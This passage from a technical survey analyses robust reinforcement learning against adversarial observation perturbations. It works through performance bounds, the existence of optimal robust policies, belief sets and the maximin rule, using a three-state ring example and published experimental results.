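V(s) − W(s) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] Q_W(s,a) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − W(s′)]

The first term is the loss from changing the action probabilities now, and the second is the discounted future loss. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves the same relation, summed over a run of fixed length, under the name "value difference lemma".

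At worst, the adversary shifts a probability of δ from the best action to the worst. The first term is therefore at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest Q_W in that state. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) states this inequality for expectations in general. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ). If D is the largest loss in any state, the second term is at most γD. So D ≤ δ/(1 − γ) + γD, and hence:

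D ≤ δ/(1 − γ)²

When γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10,000δ.

The published bound is looser. Its constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward, or 19,802 for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) but left out a division by 1 − γ in one term. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected the constant to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward, or 20,000 here. The derivation above gives the same figure if rewards range from −1 to 1, because the gap in Q_W is then twice as large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original constant is still valid because it exceeds the 10,000 given by that derivation.

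### Testing the bound

The return in this setting lies between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. With a constant of 19,802, the bound is therefore informative only if δ is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. This requires that no allowed observation, in any state, shifts more than half a percentage point of probability between actions. The tighter constant of 10,000 raises the limit to 0.01. With the corrected constant, the limit for a general discount factor γ is (1 − γ)/2. For the radio receiver, where γ = 0.3, the limit would be 0.35, which is much easier to meet.

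On the ring, the coin-flip policy has δ = 0, and the bound correctly gives a loss of 0. The policy that is best without attacks has δ = 1, and its bound is 19,802, though the actual loss is 100. An intermediate policy picks the right action for its observation with probability 0.6. It earns 0.6 per step when observations are correct and 0.4 under the worst attack, so its value falls by 20, from 60 to 40. Its δ is 0.2, and the published bound on the loss is about 3,960.

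The bound is so loose on the ring because a mistake there loses little reward. After a wrong action, the agent can still earn 1 per step from its new state. Suppose instead that a robot earns 1 for every step it remains on a ledge and nothing once it has fallen. With correct readings it never steps off, but a false reading makes it step off with probability 0.001. Its value falls from 100 to 90.9, a loss of 9.1, while the bound derived above is 10. As the probability of a mistake shrinks, the ratio of the loss to δ approaches 10,000, so no smaller constant can hold for every MDP with these rewards and this discount factor. A useful bound for an agent that can recover from its mistakes would have to depend on the environment as well as the policy.

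Total variation distance is also not very informative for controllers with continuous actions. If a controller outputs a single steering angle without randomness, changing that angle by a thousandth of a degree gives δ = 1. If it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the angle, keeping δ below 0.005 means the intended angle can shift by no more than about 0.0125σ. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) recommends the Wasserstein distance as more informative because it accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. The paper proves a second version of its performance bound using that distance, for value functions that change at a limited rate between states.

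Andam and colleagues also tightened the bound by replacing the largest total variation distance with an average over the states that the policy visits when nobody attacks it. An average is enough because the adversary cannot push the agent off its usual path without first changing an action on that path. If false observations can change the action probabilities by 0.2 in 1% of these visits (counted with discounting) and not at all in the rest, the average is 0.002. The corrected bound then limits the loss to 40 out of 100, while the version that uses the largest distance gives 4,000.

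## Does a best robust policy exist?

The answer depends on what "best" means when the starting state can vary. Let W(s; π) be the worst-case value of a policy π that starts in state s. There are three natural definitions:

- A policy is best from every starting state if, for each s, its W(s; π) is at least as high as any other policy's. Zhang and colleagues define an optimal robust policy this way.
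- A policy is best for a given starting distribution μ if it maximises the average Σₛ μ(s) W(s; π).
- A policy is best for the worst starting state if it maximises the lowest of the values W(s; π).

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best for a given distribution of starting states, for the worst starting state, and from every starting state. An SA-MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary policy that is best for a given distribution and one that is best for the worst starting state, but it may have none that is best from every starting state. Sun and Zheng require their leader-follower equilibrium to be best from every starting state. Some SA-MDPs therefore have no such equilibrium, so they aim for an approximate one. All the policies compared below are stationary, although an agent that uses past observations can sometimes earn more, as Kaplowitz and colleagues argue.

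### Comparing policies on the ring

A stationary policy for the three-state ring is defined by its probabilities of staying after seeing S1, S2 and S3. Suppose a policy stays with probability p when it sees S1. The adversary can show S1 at every step, which makes the policy behave like one that ignores its observations and always stays with probability p. The worst attack does at least as much damage as this one. So for every policy, some policy that ignores its observations does at least as well from all three starting states, and we only need to compare policies of that kind.

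The adversary has no influence on such a policy. The agent earns p per step on average while it is in S2 or S3, and 1 − p while it is in S1. Let f be the share of its time that it spends in S1, with later steps discounted. Its value is then

W = 100 [ p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f ]

Let a = 1 − 0.99p and b = 0.99(1 − p). Solving the three Bellman equations gives f = a²/(a² + ab + b²) for a start in S1. The numerator is b² for a start in S2 and ab for a start in S3.

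| Probability of staying | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always move) | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 (coin flip) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 42.8 |
| 1 (always stay) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |

An agent that starts in S1 should leave and then stay where it is, but a stationary policy can't depend on whether the agent has already left. Staying with probability 0.9 is a compromise. The agent leaves S1 after ten steps on average, then spends an average of ten steps in each of S2 and S3 before it returns. From S1, the optimal probability of staying, p, is about 0.903, which gives 60.73. This policy is also the best for the worst starting state, because S1 is the worst start whenever p is above 0.5, and no policy with p at or below 0.5 guarantees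 more than 50.

### Why no policy is best from every start

Always staying earns 100 from S2, so a policy that is best from every start must also earn 100 from there. Among policies that ignore their observations, only always staying does so, because a policy that might leave S2 will sometimes miss a reward. But always staying earns 0 from S1, where flipping a coin earns 50. So no policy that ignores its observations is best from every start. A policy that uses its observations can't be best from every start either, because some policy that ignores them does at least as well from each one.

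Zhang and colleagues prove the result slightly differently. They argue that to earn 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must stay when it sees either state. If it might move when it sees S1, the adversary can show it S1 in the other two states and lower their values. The policy must therefore always stay, so it earns nothing from S1.

They also use the ring to show that deterministic policies are not enough. Of the eight, six stay on some observations and move on others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and hold their return to 0. Of the other two, one always stays and one always moves, and each does worse than the coin flip from at least one start. Always staying beats the coin flip from S2, from S3 and on average, so random policies are not better in general. From S1, however, the best random policy earns 60.7 and the best deterministic one earns 33.7.

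A conference reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues was not surprised that optimal policies are random, because randomising generally helps in a two-player zero-sum game. This explains why deterministic policies fail, but the lack of a best policy is due to the conflict between starting states.

### Existence for a given starting distribution

The conflict disappears once we fix how much each starting state counts. If there are finitely many states and actions, a best policy then exists:

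1. A stationary policy is a list of action probabilities, one set for each observation. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, hence compact.
2. Suppose two policies differ by at most δ in total variation distance on every observation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Against any one adversary, their values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ)², by the derivation at the end of the previous section. Their worst-case values can't differ by more than that either. So W(s; π) is a continuous function of π for every s.
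3. The average Σₛ μ(s) W(s; π) is then continuous as well, and a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum.

The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so the same argument shows that some policy maximizes the minimum of W(s; π) over starting states. The argument does not show that a single policy is best from every starting state, because different policies may maximize W(s; π) for different s.

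The third step doesn't give a method for finding the maximum. On the ring, we could try many values of p, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations that need separate probabilities. The grid must also be fine when γ = 0.99, because a change of 0.0001 in the probabilities can change the value by up to 1.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the corresponding result for several agents. The agents share one reward, and each has its own adversary, which can show the agent any state in that adversary's permitted set. Again, there may be no team policy that is best from every starting state. If states and actions are finite, however, some team policy always maximises the average worst-case value over a given starting distribution. This proof also relies on continuity.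 The discounted reward at step t depends continuously on the policies and is at most γᵗ times the largest reward, so the infinite sum is also continuous.

Han and colleagues also considered Nash equilibria, in which no agent or adversary can gain by changing only its own rule. The players have an equilibrium in each state taken separately, but these equilibria can conflict, so an equilibrium that holds from every state need not exist. They found a unique solution to an equation for an agent's robust value in each state. But with a single agent, this is the equation V(s) = max_π (T_πV)(s) from the section on uncertain dynamics, whose solution is only the best clean value.

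If the ring's agent always starts in S1, an equilibrium does exist, in which the agent stays with probability 0.903 and the adversary always shows S1. Even if the adversary had to announce this attack first, no stationary policy could earn more than 60.73 against it, so the order in which the two sides commit doesn't matter here.

### How the best policy depends on the start

With a uniform starting distribution, the average value on the ring is 100(1 + p)/3, so always staying is best, as it was with the stuck sensor. If S1 becomes more likely while the other two states remain equally likely, always staying remains best until the probability of S1 passes about 0.336, just above a third. When that probability reaches one half, the best policy stays with probability 0.95 and averages 63.6, while always staying averages 50.

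A policy that is best for one starting distribution can also be suboptimal later in the same run. An agent that starts in S1 does best by staying with probability 0.903. Once it reaches S2, this policy earns about 66, while always staying would earn 100. In an ordinary MDP, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal, and dynamic programming relies on this property when it works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The property fails here for stationary policies.

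For a given starting distribution, more than one policy may reach the highest average value. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms, each with probability one half, and can never leave. Action 1 earns 1 per step in room A and nothing in room B, action 2 does the reverse, and the adversary can make either room look like the other. If the agent takes action 1 with probability q whatever it sees, it earns 100q in A and 100(1 − q) in B, for an average of 50. Every q is optimal by this measure, even though the value in room A can be anything from 0 to 100. Only q = 0.5 maximizes the value from the worst starting room.

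If two policies are both best from every starting state, they have the same value in each state, because each must do at least as well as the other.

### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

In the ring and the two rooms, the adversary can hide the information that determines the best action. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that this is rare in practice, because slightly altering an image from a video game usually doesn't change the best action. They therefore assumed that no allowed perturbation changes the best action in any state.

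Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, turned this assumption about the environment into a limit on the adversary. Let Q*(s,a) be the best clean value after taking action a in state s. The intrinsic neighbourhood of s contains only those allowed observations that have the same best actions as s:

B*(s) = { ŝ ∈ B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(ŝ,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a) }

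Here argmax means the set of actions with the highest value. An intrinsic SA-MDP is an SA-MDP whose adversary must choose from B*(s). In the ring, this adversary must report S1 correctly. It may show S2 as S3 or S3 as S2 because staying is best in both, so it can do no harm.

In an intrinsic SA-MDP, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy from every starting state. Given the observation ŝ, this policy takes an action that is best in ŝ, and by the definition of B*(s) that action is also best in the true state s. The policy therefore achieves the best clean value under every allowed attack, and no policy's worst-case value can exceed that.

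More generally, by the same reasoning, a policy achieves the best clean value under attack exactly when every action it might take on an observation is best in all the true states that could have produced that observation. The lift with floors three metres apart meets this condition.

### An operator that is not a contraction

Li and colleagues reach their result through an operator on guesses Q at the action values:

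(T_car Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) min_{ŝ ∈ B(s′)} Q(s′, argmax_{a′} Q(ŝ,a′))

The subscript stands for "consistent adversarial robust". In the next state s′, the adversary looks for an observation ŝ that leads the agent to a bad action. The agent takes the action that has the highest Q-value at ŝ, but its value depends on the true state s′.

The operator is not a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the adversary can show states X and Y as each other, and the next state is always X. Take two Q-functions that both value action 1 at 100 and action 2 at 0 in X. In Y, the first values the actions at 1.1 and 1.0, and the second values them at 1.0 and 1.1. An agent using the first Q-function takes action 1 whatever it sees, but if it uses the second, the adversary can make it take action 2 in X by showing it Y. The two Q-functions differ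 by at most 0.1, but applying the operator makes them differ by 100γ.

The usual proof that a fixed point exists therefore does not apply. Li and colleagues proved directly that Q* is a fixed point in an intrinsic SA-MDP and equals the optimal robust policy's worst-case action values. They also showed that applying the operator repeatedly gets close to Q* if rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. The remaining error is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so it does not vanish with more iterations.

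Without the restriction on the adversary, a fixed point may be useless for finding a robust policy. On the original ring, the operator has exactly one fixed point, where every action value equals the immediate reward, which is 1 for moving in S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. Acting on these values gives the policy that is best without attacks, but its worst-case value under attack is 0.

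### How common are the exceptional states?

The restriction to B*(s) would matter little if it rarely excluded anything. A state s is exceptional if B(s) contains an observation whose best actions differ from those of s. All three states of the ring are exceptional, but Li and colleagues study continuous states of d numbers, with finitely many actions. They proved that if the state space has no gaps, every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where actions tie for best or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They conclude that in complex tasks the exceptional states have a volume of order εᵈ, which is tiny when d is large.

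They proved this rate only for continuous action values with finitely many ties. Each tie then accounts for at most one ball of radius ε, whose volume is proportional to εᵈ. If different actions are best in different regions, every continuous path between the regions must cross a tie. When d is 2 or more, finitely many points can't block every path across a state space such as a square or a cube, so the ties must form a boundary, which is a curve when d is 2 and a surface when d is 3. With only finitely many ties, one action would be best everywhere in such a space, and the controller could ignore its observations.

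The exceptional states therefore fill a band on both sides of each boundary, whose volume is of order ε. Suppose a state consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the best action changes when the first number passes 0.5. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, every state whose first number lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is exceptional. These states make up 10% of the state space, whereas a single ball of radius ε fills one ten-billionth of it.

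The assumption in the 2024 paper is even stronger. Suppose no perturbation of size ε changes the best action anywhere. If the state space has no gaps, any two states are connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the best action stays the same at each step, so a single action must be best everywhere. The 2025 version avoids this consequence by restricting the adversary instead of the environment.

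Li and colleagues argue that in tasks with sparse rewards, the states where Q* jumps form a set of zero volume. However, the band of width ε around such a set can still have positive volume, as it does around a surface. In the example of the car and the wall, the value of turning jumps at the end of the wall, and every drive to the goal passes through the band around that point.

The volume of the exceptional states also doesn't determine how often an agent is in one. A controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right tries to keep the pole upright, and it switches between the two pushes near that position. In 2020, a reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked what happens if a policy needs to change sharply in some neighbourhood.

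No independent reply to the εᵈ estimate seems to have appeared in print.

### What smoothness still guarantees

The ordinary optimal policy can nevertheless be nearly as good as any other under attack. Suppose Q*(s,a) changes by at most L per unit of distance in s for every action. Let a* be the best action in the true state s, and â the best action in the observation ŝ. Moving from s to ŝ changes the value of each action by at most Lε, and â is worth at least as much as a* in ŝ. So â can be worse than a* in s by at most 2Lε. Let D be the largest total loss from any start. Then D ≤ 2Lε + γD, which gives

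D ≤ 2Lε/(1 − γ)

No policy exceeds the best clean value, so none can beat the ordinary optimal policy's worst-case value by more than this bound from any starting state. The exceptional states may be common, but an error near a tie reduces the value only slightly because the competing actions have similar values there. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if Lε is below 0.5. At a jump, such as the one at the end of the wall, no finite L exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

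The argument of Li and colleagues is also plausible for images. Sun and Zheng note that adding noise to each pixel mostly produces images that the game could never produce. If only one real game image lies within ε of each altered image, the true state can still be identified, and a suitable policy can earn as much reward as it would without the attack. In the 2025 experiments, an agent trained on this principle earned nearly the same scores on four Atari games with and without a ten-step gradient attack. This is consistent with the theory, though a stronger attack might lower the scores.

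Results from simulated robots are harder to interpret. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) kept the intrinsic model and compared ordinary training with training against a worst-case adversary on four walking and running tasks. Adversarial training cut the clean return by 32% to 72%. On the four-legged robot, the clean return fell from 5,381 to 1,709, while the return under the strongest attack tested rose from −3,107 to 1,648.

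They attribute the loss of clean return to the training algorithm, which improves the policy in small steps and can get stuck at a robust but mediocre one. They constructed an intrinsic SA-MDP with two states and two actions where this happens even though one policy is best both with and without attacks. Poor optimisation alone can therefore cause such a loss. But it may not explain all of the loss on the robots, because the existence theorem assumes finitely many actions and the robots' actions are continuous. If the best motor force changes with every small change in the state, B*(s) may contain only s. The theorem then covers only an adversary that reports the true state, while the attacks in these tests could shift each measurement by 0.05 to 0.15.

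## What does memory of past observations add?

An agent that knows it starts in S1 of the three-state ring can earn 100 whatever the adversary shows it. It moves once, for a reward of 1, and then stays in S2 forever, so its return is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The best stationary policy earns only 60.7 from S1, because its actions can't depend on whether the agent has already moved.

An agent that doesn't know its starting state can still use memory if it sees its rewards, although Sun and Zheng, for example, hide them at deployment. It begins by staying for one step. A reward of 1 means that it is in S2 or S3, so it keeps staying and earns 100. A reward of 0 means that it is in S1, so it moves and then stays, for a return of 0.99 × 100 = 99. It therefore secures 99 from the worst start, while the best stationary policy secures 60.7. (Choosing the first action at random, with suitable probabilities,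 raises the 99 to about 99.4.)

If the agent sees no rewards either, its past observations tell it nothing, because the adversary may show any state at any time. But it can still remember its own actions. Suppose it draws the number 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, moves that many times and then stays:

| Start | No moves | One move | Two moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 100 | 99.0 | 66.3 |
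| S2 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 66.3 |
| S3 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 66.3 |

If the agent remembers only its own actions, its guarantee rises from 60.7 to 66.3. The other 33 points of improvement come from the information in the rewards.

Memory does not produce a policy that is best from every starting state. The agent must move on its first step to earn 100 from S1, but must stay on its first step to earn 100 from S2, so an agent that can't tell the two states apart can't do both.

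### Belief sets

In the ring, the adversary can hide the state completely. When perturbation sets are smaller, past observations do help, because they rule out some of the states that the latest observation allows. The belief set M contains every true state that is consistent with what the agent has observed and done. The agent updates it at each step:

1. **Filter.** The agent receives an observation ŝ and keeps only the states in which the adversary could have shown it: M′ = {s ∈ M : ŝ ∈ B(s)}. For a norm ball this is the overlap of M with the ball around ŝ.
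2. **Act.** The agent chooses an action a on the basis of M′.
3. **Propagate.** The new M contains every state s′ that a can lead to from some state in M′, that is, every s′ with p(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in M′.

The true state remains in the set if the first M contains it and the agent has the correct dynamics and B. If the adversary exceeds its budget, the filter may remove the true state or leave the set empty. The filter does not weigh states by probability, so a next state with a one-in-a-million chance stays in the set until an observation excludes it.

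Belief sets come from minimax control, the branch of control theory that plans for the worst case. Witsenhausen in the late 1960s, and Bertsekas and Rhodes in papers from 1971 and 1973, studied how to control systems when disturbances and measurement errors have known bounds but no known probabilities.

A car drives exactly two metres per step, and its GPS can be wrong by up to one metre. A reading of 10 puts the car between 9 and 11, so after one step it is between 11 and 13. If the next reading is 11.4, the car must also be between 10.4 and 12.4. The overlap runs from 11 to 12.4, so the agent's uncertainty has fallen from 2 metres to 1.4.

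The uncertainty fell by 0.6 metres because the GPS error changed by 0.6 metres between the two readings. If the error had stayed the same, the second interval would have been the first shifted by the move, and the agent would have learned nothing from it. An adversary that wants to keep this agent uncertain should therefore hold its error constant. Perfectly accurate readings have a constant error of zero, so they also leave the agent with the full 2 metres of uncertainty.

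The belief set does not always contain everything the agent should remember. Take the two rooms from the previous section, where action 1 earns 1 per step in room A, action 2 earns 1 per step in room B, and the agent can't tell which room it is in. After ten steps of action 1, the agent has earned 10 if it is in A and 0 if it is in B. To raise the lower of these two possible totals, it should switch to action 2. But its belief set is still {A, B}, so to know when to switch, the agent must also remember how much it would have earned so far in each possible state.

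### A game in which only the adversary sees the state

Game theorists model a contest between an adversary and an agent with memory as a partially observable stochastic game. These games are generally very hard to solve because each player must form beliefs about the state, about the other player's beliefs, about the other player's beliefs about the first player's beliefs, and so on.

The regress disappears when one player knows the state and the whole history, even if the other knows only its own actions and observations. The informed player can work out what its opponent believes, and the uninformed player has no hidden beliefs to guess at. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) studies games of this kind in which both players move at the same time. But an SA-MDP also fits this form if we split each step into two halves,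 each with a discount factor of √γ, so that only the adversary's choice matters in the first half and only the agent's matters in the second.

The belief b in these games is a probability distribution over states. The value V(b) is the most the agent can guarantee on average when the starting state is drawn from b. It satisfies a Bellman equation over beliefs:

V(b) = max_π min_ν E[ R(s,a) + γV(b′) ]

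π and ν are the two players' rules for the current step, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the adversary follows ν. Horák and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the game's value. As in an ordinary MDP, discounting makes this operator a contraction, so the value is unique when there are finitely many states, actions and observations and γ is below 1.

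The value is also a convex function of b. Against any fixed policy of the agent, the adversary can choose its best attack separately for each starting state, because it sees that state. The policy's worst-case value is then Σₛ b(s) W(s; π), which is linear in b, and the highest of many linear functions is convex. On the ring only three policies matter when the agent sees no rewards. They are to move zero, one or two times and then stay, so

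V(b) = max { 100(b₂ + b₃), 100b₁ + 99b₂, 99.01b₁ + 99b₃ }

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the probabilities of starting in S1, S2 and S3. An agent that is certain of its starting state has a value of 100. If all three starts are equally likely, the value is 66.7, and the lowest value for any b is 66.3. By the minimax theorem, this lowest value equals the best guarantee from the worst start. No policy without access to rewards can therefore improve on the random plan in the table above.

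Without discounting, some games with hidden states have no uniform value, which is a payoff that players can approximately guarantee with the same strategies in every sufficiently long game. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) cites a 2016 counterexample by Ziliotto. Neither player sees the state in that counterexample, so it does not settle whether a uniform value exists when the adversary sees the state.

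### The cost of finding the best defence

We can represent V(b) exactly by a list of linear functions, as we did for the ring, but the list can grow very fast. According to Horák and colleagues, each round of exact value iteration in the single-player case turns a list of n functions into one of |A| × n^|O|, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. With two actions and three observations, the list grows from 1 function to 2, then 16, then 8,192, then about a trillion. Many of these functions are not the highest at any belief, so a program can discard them, but finding them also takes time.

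Their algorithm avoids the full list by keeping an upper and a lower bound on V and narrowing the gap only at beliefs that matter for play from the given start. It solved games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions, which is enough for a detailed grid but far too few for a controller that takes camera images as input.

McMahan and colleagues showed that, unlike a worst attack, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute when the adversary can falsify observations, so no method is likely to be efficient in general. This is because defending against even one fixed, known attack requires solving a POMDP, which is NP-hard to approximate. If the agent sees the true state and the adversary can interfere only with states, actions and rewards, an optimal stationary defence takes polynomial time to compute.

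Some cases are still easy. For the lava grid described earlier, McMahan and colleagues computed a defence in which the agent walks between the two regions where the adversary can act. The agent still earns the full 3 under the strongest attack, because it never relies on an observation that the adversary could have changed.

### The maximin rule

When an exact solution is out of reach, an agent can use a simpler rule. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the method of Sun and Zheng, keeps a table or network of action values Q(s,a) for true states, and chooses the action whose lowest value over the belief set is highest:

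a = argmaxₐ min_{s ∈ M′} Q(s,a)

Suppose the agent uses the clean action values of the ring. In every state, the rewarding action is worth 100 and the other is worth 99, because the agent loses one reward but acts correctly from the next step on. If the agent knows it starts in S1, M′ = {S1} and it moves. The belief set becomes {S2} and it stays, earning the full 100. If it doesn't know its start, M′ always contains all three states. Both actions then have a worst value of 99, so they tie. An agent that breaks the tie by staying earns nothing from S1. The value of 99 is not guaranteed, because it assumes that the agent will know the true state from the next step on.

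Sun and Zheng therefore apply the rule during learning as well. In each round of the version they analyse, the program derives the agent's maximin policy from the current action values, finds the observations that harm this policy most, and updates the values as if the agent and the adversary will keep acting this way. This update is a contraction for a fixed policy, but here the policy changes with the values, so the values may never converge.

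This happens in the ring if moving out of S3 earns 0.01 instead of 0 and the agent knows nothing about the state. If the agent plans to stay at later steps, staying now has a worst value of 0 (from S1) and moving has a worst value of 0.01 (from S3), so the rule picks moving. If it plans to move at later steps, staying now has a worst value of 33.7 and moving has a worst value of 33.3, so the rule picks staying. Each plan produces values that lead the rule to pick the other action, so the algorithm has no fixed point to converge to.

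Sun and Zheng nevertheless bounded the loss. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state changes, with rates l_r and l_p, and that no reward exceeds R_max. Let L = l_r + l_p|S|R_max/(1 − γ), where |S| is the number of states. In the long run, the difference between the best clean action values and those of the pessimistic policy under attack is at most

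(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × 2γεL

With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 19,900 and the bound is about 39,400Lε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when Lε is below about 0.0025.

The theorem also does little to show whether the maximin rule is worth using. Under the same assumptions, L limits how fast the clean action values change, so the previous section's bound for the ordinary optimal policy applies and equals 200Lε. The guarantee for the policy that ignores the adversary is therefore almost 200 times tighter than the theorem's. The theorem shows only that the loss from pessimism is bounded, so the case for the rule has to come from experiments.

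In a continuous grid world with a prize and a bomb, Sun and Zheng replaced the exact belief set with guesses from a recurrent neural network trained to estimate the true state from the history. With ε = 0.5 and a gradient attack, the full method, which combines these guesses with the maximin rule, had an average return of 176. A standard deep Q-network, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in the observed state, averaged −53. Removing history from the full method lowered its average to −71, and removing only the maximin rule lowered it to 46. Each figure comes from ten episodes, and the standard deviation for history alone was 134, but drops of 130 or more are hard to attribute to chance.

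For images, the belief set came instead from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model turned each attacked frame of the game Pong into several clean candidate frames. Under a strong attack that changed each pixel by up to 15/255, the full method scored 19.3 out of 21. Using a single candidate frame without the maximin rule scored 18.8, while using the maximin rule with frames drawn at random from within the attack's bound scored −21. The defence in Pong therefore depends almost entirely on recovering the true frame from the current image, which leaves little uncertainty for the maximin rule to handle.

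### Training target or test-time rule?

Sun and Zheng's method uses worst-case reasoning both in learning and in choosing actions after training. If the learned values were robust by themselves, the agent could drop the search over the belief set after training and decide much faster. To test this, Venkatesh and colleagues trained one agent with the pessimistic method and another with the ordinary Q-learning target, both on the same kind of attacked experience. They then ran each set of learned values with the maximin rule and with the greedy rule, which takes the best action for the observed state.

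Their main test was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of −1 per step, 10 for reaching gold and −10 for hitting a bomb. The adversary could report the true cell or any adjacent one, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. They trained agents with 500 random seeds and evaluated each agent against 21 trained attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief set. The last column takes the lowest return for each seed, across all attackers and the no-attack case, and averages it over seeds.

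| Learned values | Rule after training | Return without attack | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7.4 | −969 |
| Pessimistic target | Maximin | −687 | −744 |
| Pessimistic target | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Ordinary target, attacked data | Maximin | −732 | −848 |
| Ordinary target, attacked data | Greedy | 7.5 | −950 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule used after training. The maximin rule had a higher lowest return than the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic values and on 76.4% with the ordinary values. When both agents used the maximin rule, the pessimistic target did better on 65.4% of seeds.

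The averages are less clear-cut. Starting from the ordinary values, switching to the maximin rule raises the lowest return by 102, and then switching to the pessimistic target adds another 104. The pessimistic target doesn't help with the greedy rule, so an agent can't drop the search and keep the protection.

The protection also greatly reduced returns on this grid. Without any attack, the full method returned −687 because about 70% of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. The greedy rule typically reached the gold with the same learned values, so the values did not cause the problem. But after filtering, the belief set still contained 3.6 cells on average, often including cells next to the bomb, and the maximin rule avoided every action that could be bad in any of them. On 268 of the 500 seeds, no attacker produced a lower return than accurate reports did.

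The car example suggests that this happens because accurate reports keep the belief set centred on the true state at nearly its full size, while false reports often contradict each other and rule states out. The belief set was indeed smaller under attack, at 2.5 cells. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief set is large or the best actions have similar values. On this grid, size alone would not show when to use the rule, because the set was larger without an attack.

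Sun and Zheng had left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's beliefs, and on this grid it could. The full method averaged −159 against three attackers that knew only the true cell, and −435 against three that also saw its belief set. Tests with attackers that ignore the agent's memory can therefore greatly overstate the agent's robustness.

On a continuous version of the grid, all of the measured protection came from the rule used after training. The program computed the belief set there as a rectangle from the exact dynamics, and the swap covered five seeds. Against an attack that searched for the most damaging observation, the maximin rule averaged 0.8 with the pessimistic values and 1.9 with the ordinary ones, while the greedy rule averaged −15.4 and −17.0. Without an attack, the maximin rule lowered the average score by at most 1.6 points.

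This grid also provides the most direct measurement of what memory adds. Venkatesh and colleagues trained another agent that kept no history and applied the maximin rule to every state within the perturbation bound of the latest observation. Under the same attack, it averaged −26.0 over ten seeds, while the agent with memory averaged 2.0. It did worse than standard Q-learning, which has no defence and averaged −20.8. Even without an attack, the agent without memory did badly, scoring −0.6.

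In the third test, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues added the maximin rule to a standard network without further training. The maximin rule kept the pole up for all 500 steps under both random noise and a random search for bad observations, while the greedy rule with the same network averaged 291 and 300 steps, respectively. The advantage depends on the budget. In a variant where the adversary controlled the pole's sensors, the worst average under attack fell to 140 steps when the budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, though this variant used only two seeds.

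The search made each decision about 7 times slower on the small grid, 2 times slower on the continuous one and 34 times slower for the pole, where it checked 16 possible states. Even the slowest decision took only about a millisecond. The search would take much longer with more measurements, because a grid with two points per measurement has 2ᵈ points for d measurements. The agent also needs an accurate model of the dynamics to compute a set that is certain to contain the true state. A learned belief, like that of Sun and Zheng, does not guarantee this.

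### How much sensor error a policy with memory tolerates

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* gives a method for finding how wrong a POMDP's sensor model can be before an existing policy loses more than the designer will accept. Given the assumed probability O(o|s) of each observation o in state s and an acceptable loss Δ, the method finds the largest δ such that the policy loses at most Δ even if every one of these probabilities is wrong by up to δ.

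For example, suppose the ring's sensor reports only whether the state is S1, and it is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that trusts the sensor picks the rewarding action with probability 0.9 at every step and has a return of 90. If the error rate rises by δ, the return falls by 100δ. A designer who accepts a loss of 5 can tolerate a δ of 0.05, which raises the error rate to 15%.

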